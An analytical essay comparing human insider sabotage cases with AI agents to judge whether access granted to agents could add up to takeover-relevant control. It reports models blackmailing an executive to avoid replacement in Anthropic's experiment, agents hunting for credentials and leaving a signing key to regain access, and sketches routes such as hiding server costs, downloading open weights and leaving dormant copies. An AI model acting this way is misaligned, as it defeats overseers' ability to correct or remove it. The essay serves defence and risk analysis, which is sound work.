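The attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of the Linux operating system, depended on a false identity. The programmer Russ Cox reconstructs it in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes to the project, which one volunteer maintained. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained about the volunteer's slow progress and pressed him to share the work. He gradually gave Jia Tan the right to publish new versions.

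In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that would have let its creators run commands on many Linux servers. Five weeks later, a Microsoft engineer named Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and traced the delay to the backdoor. Few production servers had installed that version by then. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

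The Jia Tan case is the best human precedent for an AI that behaves well until it has enough access to do serious harm. The maintainer sensibly gave a newcomer more responsibility as their work proved reliable. The work stayed reliable for more than two years, which is a warning to anyone who plans to extend an agent's permissions because of its record.

### How far the access went

| Case | Access | Skill needed | Damage | Time before anyone stopped it | Recovery |
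|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, 2012–13 | Administrator at the NSA | Little beyond the job | Secrets published | Nearly a year | Impossible for published secrets |
| Childs, 2007–08 | Sole administrator of a city network | Expert, but all part of the job | City locked out of administration | Over a year | 12 days after his removal |
| Boden, 2000 | Knowledge and equipment from a former job | Knowledge of one control system | 800,000 liters of sewage spilled | About two months | Cleanup, and his arrest |
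| Ramesh, 2018 | Cloud access after resigning | A short program | 16,000 accounts shut down | Too late, since the code ran the same day | Up to two weeks |
| Lu, 2019 | Developer's account | Ordinary programming | Thousands of users locked out | At least five weeks | Losses of hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Akhters, 2025 | Account left open after dismissal | Database commands | About 96 databases deleted | An hour or more | Partial, with some records reportedly lost |
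| XZ Utils, 2021–24 | Publishing rights earned over two years | Very high | Backdoor in test versions of Linux | Five weeks after release | Users returned to an older version |

Boden, Ramesh and the Akhters had already left their jobs when they did the damage, and Lu's kill switch went off as he was leaving. Only the XZ backdoor took exceptional skill. The offenders in the other cases mostly used tools and commands they knew from work, so the cases strongly support the claim that someone with privileged access can do severe damage with little or no hacking.

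None of these insiders gained lasting control of anything as large as a country's infrastructure, and there is no publicly known case of a single insider doing so. Their access covered one organization or one product, and someone outside their control could always intervene. San Francisco could call the police, Cisco could rebuild its machines, and Linux users could reinstall the previous version of XZ.

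Groups of insiders have taken over countries, however. In a military coup, officers use troops they legitimately command to seize power, and some of the resulting governments have lasted decades. A coup usually takes many officers, who risk betrayal each time they recruit another. Copies of one model might agree more easily, but they would still need a way to coordinate.

### What the statistics leave out

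The CERT program at Carnegie Mellon University has collected insider cases for more than two decades. Its best-known report on sabotage, which Keeney and colleagues wrote with the US Secret Service in 2005, covers 49 incidents in critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002.

| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The insider had administrator or other privileged access when hired | 90% |
| Something at work, such as a dismissal, triggered the attack | 92% |
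| The insider held a grievance | 85% |
| The insider had already left the organization | 59% |

Fewer than half of the insiders still had authorized access when they attacked, so Ramesh and the Akhters were fairly typical. Canceling every credential on the day someone leaves would probably prevent many such attacks.

But these percentages describe only the insiders whom organizations caught. Keeney and colleagues found that most organizations noticed only when a system failed or behaved strangely. Suppose 100 insiders break something and 100 others quietly alter records, and organizations catch 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Sabotage would then make up 90% of known cases but only half of all cases. Grievances may also be overrepresented, because investigators tend to suspect someone the company has just fired.

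Estimates of how common insider attacks are vary widely because they measure different things. Information Age cites Australian government figures in which a rogue employee or insider was involved in 27 of 404 malicious data breaches in late 2024, or 6.7%. It also cites a survey by Fortinet, a security company, in which 77% of professionals reported insider-driven data loss within 18 months. The survey counted organizations rather than incidents, and its figure may include accidents. Neither number measures the chance that a particular administrator will turn on their employer, which would be the most useful figure to compare with an AI agent's.

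### How an AI agent differs from a human insider

An agent's speed would help it more with preparation than with destruction. If the deletions took Muneeb Akhter 56 minutes, he destroyed a database about every 35 seconds, and Ramesh used a program to do his deleting. The PocketOS agent took only nine seconds, but most companies couldn't have stopped any of the three in time. Snowden, however, spent months copying documents, and an agent could copy and read them much faster.

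Operators have an advantage when removing an agent, because they can switch it off without warning. By contrast, Opexus told the Akhters they were fired while one of them could still log in, and Childs learned of his reassignment from a colleague who phoned ahead. An agent could still learn of the plan beforehand if it reads about it in someone's email. The company also has to disable every copy. Opexus disabled one twin's account but forgot the other's, and it is much easier to overlook one of 2,000 agents.

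Deterrence also works differently for AI models. Childs gave up the passwords after nine days in custody, but nobody can jail a model. A developer can delete or retrain it, and that prospect might discourage a model with aims of its own or give it a reason to act sooner. Prison doesn't deter everyone either. Both Akhters had already served sentences for computer crimes, though we can't learn from such cases how many people the threat of prison did stop.

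Employers also try to screen out dangerous people. Opexus says it ran background checks covering seven years, but it hired the brothers in 2023 and 2024, so the checks narrowly missed crimes they had pleaded guilty to in 2015. According to CyberScoop, a web search for their names would have revealed those crimes. Childs hid his convictions from the city when he applied. A developer can examine a model much more thoroughly than an employer can examine a job applicant, by running it through thousands of tests, and the results apply to every copy. However, a model may recognize a test and behave better than it would at work.

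Agents are also easier to monitor than human insiders. Childs's modems left no record and Muneeb Akhter destroyed logs, but an agent acts through software that can record each command. Its developer can also study the model's internal workings and retrain it. But retraining reliably fixes only the misbehavior that people have noticed, and a poor fix might teach the model to hide that behavior.

The comparison between human insiders and AI agents may be weakest on motive. Lu had lost responsibilities, Boden had lost a job opportunity, and the Akhters had just lost their jobs. After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced plans to cut the agency's system administrators by about 90%, largely through automation. Software doesn't have political objections to surveillance or resentment over a missed promotion, but AI agents might have motives of their own for turning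 on an employer. Anthropic tried to test this possibility in 2025.

### The blackmail experiment

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and has instructions to promote American competitiveness. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace it at 5 p.m. that day with a model that has a different goal. The researchers never suggested blackmail, but they left the model able to send emails.

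| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers varied the conditions to find out what caused this. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's goal and the company's was enough to produce harmful behavior in some models, and almost none occurred with neither. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. The models didn't need to hack anything because the company had given them access to its email.

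Critics can fairly call the scenario contrived, since a real assistant rarely learns that it will be replaced and finds a way to prevent it in the same inbox, with so few other options. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it had seen no such behavior in real deployments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, criticizes research on AI scheming more broadly for relying on anecdotes and describing models in terms that imply human intentions.

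There is also evidence that models treated the scenario as a test, but it doesn't clearly support the critics. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. This makes the behavior harder to dismiss as playing along with an obvious fiction. But the runs were grouped by what the model wrote, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

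The rates are now mainly of historical interest. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. That is a real improvement and shows the advantage of being able to retrain an insider, but it is weaker evidence about untested situations, partly because newer models are better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations.

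Measures designed for human insiders can also help with AI agents. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, gave models in the blackmail scenario a channel for reporting concerns that guaranteed a pause and an independent review. Across ten models, the average blackmail rate fell from 39% to 1.2%. Companies offer staff similar channels to give angry employees an alternative to sabotage. An agent that sincerely objects to a decision might well use such a channel, but an agent that wanted power for itself would have little reason to tell a reviewer.

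Later models have caused real trouble for other reasons. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test, and earlier versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials to finish users' tasks. Managers worried about employee sabotage watch people they have recently demoted or dismissed. With current agents, it would probably be more useful to watch those that have just been given an impossible task or denied a permission.

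## Whether the access granted adds up to takeover-relevant control

Most of the human insiders damaged one organization and then lost their access. Access matters for a takeover only if it gives an AI broad, lasting and hard-to-revoke control over computers, networks or infrastructure. Karnofsky's essay suggested five requirements, and enough is now public about agents' access to compare it roughly with each.

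| Requirement | Access agents are known to hold | What still stands in the way | What it would take to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rights to create servers in some companies' clouds and to start jobs at AI companies | Model weights that most agents can't reach, and providers that can switch servers off | Hacking to get the weights, unless anyone can download them |
| Reach into many organizations | Accounts at many companies, an unknown share of them privileged | Copies of the model have no obvious way to coordinate | Further delegation for the access, and a hidden channel for the coordination |
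| Physical infrastructure | Office networks and data from industrial plants | Separation between office and plant, and manual controls | Hacking, or further delegation if operators install AI with control of equipment |
| Persistence | Standing credentials, and in some jobs the right to create accounts | Owners can cancel credentials and rebuild machines | Hacking and concealment, or people who want the AI to keep running |
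| Resistance to removal | In some jobs, rights to disable administrators' accounts or delete backups | People with physical access, hosting companies and the police | Human cooperation, or so much dependence that nobody wants to remove the AI |

On the public evidence, granted access doesn't fully meet any of the five requirements. Reach comes closest, because meeting it would only take more of what companies are already doing. Persistence is the furthest away, because an AI that people want to remove has to get around them.

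Where the last column lists "hacking", the barrier is lower than it used to be. In an earlier study by RAND, a research organization, people attempting cyberattack exercises got no clear benefit from AI and almost never solved the harder ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that by April 2026 AI had made cyberattack skills much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

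### Servers with nothing to run

An agent that administers a company's cloud account can usually create servers. Suppose a server that can run one copy of a large model costs $30 an hour, or $21,600 for a 30-day month. If the agent could hide $50,000 a month in the company's bill, it could run two of these servers. Agents doing the same at 1,000 companies could run 2,000 copies. That is far fewer than the hundreds of millions in Karnofsky's calculation, but plenty for an AI whose main goal is to survive a shutdown.

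However, the agent may have no copy of its model to run on its hidden servers. When a company uses a closed model such as Claude, the model normally runs on computers that its developer or a cloud provider controls, and the company's systems only exchange messages with it. Administrator rights at the company therefore don't give the agent access to the model's weights. The agent could use the hidden servers to keep sending requests to the developer's model, but the developer could stop answering them.

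If an agent runs on an open-weight model and is allowed to create a server and use the internet, it can download its own weights without hacking anything. The same administrator account is therefore much more useful to it than to an agent running on a closed model. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027, and this advantage makes that prospect more worrying.

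For closed models, Gekker and colleagues suggest building networks and proving mathematically that no more than a set amount of data can leave them. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit was one gigabyte a day, copying them out would take 1,000 days. But the limit has to cover the whole network. If it applied to each agent separately, 1,000 agents could copy the weights out in a day.

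### Access that lasts because nobody looks

Much privileged access already lasts a long time. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners by CyberArk, which sells access-management products. In the survey, 91% said at least half of privileged access was always on, and only 1% had fully introduced just-in-time access. These figures cover people and ordinary programs as well as agents.

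Standing access lasts only until somebody decides to end it. To take over, a hostile AI would need access that survives that decision. The agents that attacked Hugging Face partly achieved this by leaving behind a signing key that later agents used to regain administrator access, but they had to hack to do so.

Laboratory evidence on persistence is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence that models can replicate autonomously as "speculative" because the only two studies of this had conflicting results. It rates loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability.

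None of the 19 studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real deployments. Studies of the most dangerous abilities may never do so, since no responsible researcher would let a model copy itself across the real internet. Uuk and colleagues also left out cases in which people delegate control to AI. Their review therefore helps assess what an AI could do after people try to remove it, but not how much control people will give it beforehand.

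According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, agents couldn't yet work alone long enough to carry out a takeover. That barrier has weakened. GPT-6 Astra typically worked alone for nearly two days in AISI's Zero Energy test. But staying hidden from defenders for months would be a very different task.

### Too useful to remove

An AI might prefer to keep running and still have no way to prevent a shutdown. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the preference as an inequality. An AI choosing between two policies favors continuing if

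V(continue) > V(stop),

where V is the value it expects from each policy, after counting the costs. The inequality may not hold if the AI has finished its task or another system can take over. Even if it does hold, the AI can resist only if it has actions available that would affect the shutdown.

Some agents can take actions useful in a takeover, such as disabling accounts and deleting backups, with the permissions they already have. An agent that can only read a calendar has no such permissions. Those actions wouldn't stop an engineer from unplugging a server the agent depends on, so the agent would still need people to leave the server plugged in.

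The hardest case is an AI that people can't shut down without seriously harming themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes three classes of response to a hostile AI. In the mildest, people isolate particular systems. In the next, they shut down networks and deny the AI computing power. In the most severe, they shut down power and production, and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. If hospitals depend on the same networks and electricity as the AI, governments will hesitate to go beyond the mildest response, and the AI would be hard to remove even if it had done nothing to resist.

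Gruetzemacher recommends preparing for such shutdowns by strengthening food and medicine supplies and backup power. If a shutdown would do less harm, governments would be more willing to order one, and an AI considering a takeover would have less reason to expect success. These preparations seem well worth making, particularly since they would also help in an earthquake or a war.

### What the office can tell an agent about the plant

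CISA and its partner agencies recommend separating an industrial site's control network from its office network. Even where a site does this, an agent on the office network may have a great deal of information about the plant. The agencies say that network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information are highly valuable to attackers and stay valuable for a long time. They also warn that gathering operating data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack. An agent whose job is to analyze this data would still have to break into the control network, but it would already have the information it needed to act once inside.

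Separation is weaker where a company runs its control software in the cloud, since whoever administers the cloud account may be able to reach the equipment. The agencies warn that adding AI to such systems can create further security risks. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on older automation or manual control. A hostile AI would then have to defeat the fallback as well, which is much harder if a person operates the equipment by hand.

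An AI can stop many services without reaching the physical equipment. The faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 crashed office computers at airlines, and a working aircraft can't leave if the airline can't check in its passengers. Separating the equipment from office computers therefore does more to keep an AI from operating infrastructure than to keep it from interrupting the service.

### An invented funnel

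As an example with invented numbers, suppose one model serves 10,000 organizations. It can act in production at 4,000 of them and has administrator rights at 1,000 of those. At 100 of those 1,000, it can also act without approval and damage recovery systems, such as backups and emergency accounts.

| Organizations where the model | As supposed | Last share doubled to 20% | First share halved to 20% | Both changes |
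|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in use | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Can act in production | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Also has administrator rights | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Also needs no approval and can damage recovery systems | 100 | 200 | 50 | 100 |

The final number is proportional to each of the three shares, so which unknown matters most depends on how wrong each guess could be. The ranges below are also guesses. Each row changes one share and keeps the others fixed.

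| Share | Plausible range | Organizations left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Can act in production | 20% to 60% | 50 to 150 |
| Has administrator rights, among those | 5% to 50% | 20 to 200 |
| Needs no approval and can damage recovery systems, among those | 1% to 50% | 10 to 500 |

The last share matters most because so little is known about it. In JumpCloud's July survey, 26% of organizations let agents take high-risk actions without human review. At that rate, 260 of the example's 1,000 organizations would let the model act without approval. For the total to be 100, as the example assumes, the model would have to be able to damage recovery systems at 38% of those 260. None of the surveys asked whether agents can reach the backups.

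Researchers couldn't fill in the funnel just by multiplying averages from different surveys, because the same companies may be careless in several ways. Suppose three surveys each cover a different mistake, and a tenth of companies make all three while the rest make none. Each survey would show a rate of 10%, and multiplying the rates would suggest that one company in 1,000 makes all three mistakes, when the true figure is one in ten.

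The funnel also counts every organization equally. An AI that wrecked 100 car rental companies would temporarily disrupt travel for many people, but if the 100 included a large cloud provider, the attack could also cause outages at thousands of other companies. It may therefore be more useful to know which organizations reach the end of the funnel than how many do.

### Wrecking systems and running them

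The model could do serious damage at the 100 organizations, but it would need more than that to govern them. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds. To run a power company against its owners' will, an AI would need access that survived all their attempts to cancel it, somebody to replace broken parts, and employees who kept following its instructions after learning they came from an AI.

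An AI that depends on infrastructure also has reasons not to wreck it. Gruetzemacher lists five things an advanced AI would need to operate worldwide: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. It might survive in one region with fewer. If it destroyed the power grid, it would cut off its own servers, and it would need people to do the repairs until robots could.

An AI that could destroy systems could use threats to gain some control over the people who depend on them. Ransomware gangs already get companies to pay by locking up their systems, and an AI that could destroy a hospital's records might get the hospital to obey it for a while. But making the threat would reveal that the AI was hostile. People would start canceling its credentials and moving their backups, so it would have to keep its access while they were trying to take it away.

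### How quickly people recover

The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence that people can recover quickly from widespread disruption. Less than a week after the faulty update, more than 97% of the company's Windows sensors (its program on each computer) were back online, according to CBS News' *CrowdStrike says more than 97% of Windows sensors are back online*. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) puts the figure at about 99% after ten days. The outage still cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion, according to an estimate cited by CBS News.

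These percentages come from CrowdStrike and probably overstate the recovery, because they compare the number of sensors online with the number before the update, and not every sensor crashed. Suppose ten million computers had the sensor and four million of them crashed. If 97% of the ten million were online again, 300,000 would still be down, or 7.5% of those that crashed.

Nobody was trying to prevent the repairs, either. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) describes how the company worked with CrowdStrike and outside developers to speed them up. The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which affected some 50 million people and lasted 29 hours, was also an accident.

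Waldman reports in *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* that some organizations couldn't remove the faulty update because they had lost access to their BitLocker keys, which unlock encrypted disks. That loss was accidental, but a hostile agent with the right permissions could delete such keys before crashing anything, which is why the last step of the funnel includes recovery systems.

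People would also have to remove the AI before restarting the systems. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI might leave dormant copies on many devices, so lifting a shutdown too early would let it return. Checking for copies could take far longer than restoring data, and an AI that had administered the systems for a year would know where to hide them.

Hitting many organizations at once would slow recovery further. Suppose the available specialists can rebuild ten companies at a time and each group takes two weeks. They would need 20 weeks to rebuild 100 companies and nearly four years to rebuild 1,000. Some of those companies would fail before then. This would be a disaster, but it wouldn't put the AI in charge. Stix and colleagues would probably call it bounded loss of control.

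### Grants that look harmless one at a time

An agent can also end up with dangerous access without anyone making an obviously dangerous decision. Suppose a hospital's IT department grants an agent the following rights over a year:

1. In January, it may read the server logs.
2. In March, it may restart servers.
3. In June, it may create accounts for new staff.
4. In September, it may manage the backups.
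5. In November, it may act without approval at night, because the engineers are tired of being on call.

Each decision to grant an agent another permission may be reasonable, and a different person might make each one. Over time, the permissions can together let the agent create an administrator account at 3 a.m., delete the backups and crash the servers. Five permissions can form 26 combinations of two or more, and someone who reviews each request by itself considers none of them.

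Stix and colleagues call this gradual buildup a "creeping problem". They argue that the risk changes whenever an AI's capabilities, permissions or use change, so passing an earlier assessment proves little. The hospital should therefore also review the agent's access when it upgrades the underlying model, even if it grants the agent no new rights.

The hospital could reveal the buildup by comparing everything the agent can do now, including what it can reach through other programs, with everything it could do a year ago. This would require old versions of the hospital's access rules. Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping them, so that auditors can also check past actions against the rules that applied at the time. The hospital could also make every permission expire after a year, so that somebody has to approve the whole set again.

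A drill would test the result more directly. The hospital could cancel all the agent's credentials one Sunday and try to restore a copy of its systems from backup without the agent's help. If the staff can't do it, the agent has become harder to remove than anyone intended. The drill would take a weekend's work and would also prepare the hospital for an ordinary ransomware attack.

A model might gain administrator access across many companies without anyone noticing the total. If 1,000 companies each make the same model an administrator, each company knows only about its own administrator account. The model's developer knows how many customers it has, but not necessarily what rights they have given the model. Cloud companies could help by reporting how many administrator roles the agents running on each model hold.

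### How the three views could respond

Sabien could answer that the number of organizations would keep growing beyond 100. He could also question whether an AI would ever have to run anything against its owners' will. If it does its job well, the owners will pay for its upkeep, their staff will follow its instructions, and nobody will try to remove it. In his essay for MIRI, he suggests that a superintelligence might need the economy's resources only until it has its own power supply and supply chains.

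This is a good reply, because the AI would build the means of lasting control while people are still cooperating. But power plants take years and thousands of workers to build. The AI would need to hide its purpose from all those workers, or be so trusted that nobody asked about it. That is much easier to imagine for the superintelligence Sabien has in mind than for any system in use in 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor could point out that the final step of the funnel is fairly easy to fix. If every company moved its backups and emergency accounts out of its agents' reach, the 100 would fall to zero, and the agents could carry on with almost all their work. In their Knight Institute essay, they make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risks, and the recovery from the CrowdStrike outage supports that approach. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they also stress the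 long causal chain between more capable AI and its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene.

However, they need people to take those chances. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarizes their expectation that controlling AI will take up a growing share of people's work. But in JumpCloud's surveys, the share of organizations requiring human review of high-risk actions has fallen. Moving backups is more dependable than review because a company has to do it only once, but somebody still has to think of it before the accident.

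On the middle view, the danger depends on what the AI could do from inside the 100 organizations. Even an AI that hacks poorly could wreck them, but the other 9,900 could help rebuild. One that hacks well could use them to reach the others, for example by adding a backdoor to software they sell or by finding their customers' passwords. The easiest targets would be the 900 organizations where the model is already an administrator but needs approval or can't damage the recovery systems, because it would have only one or two barriers left to break at each.
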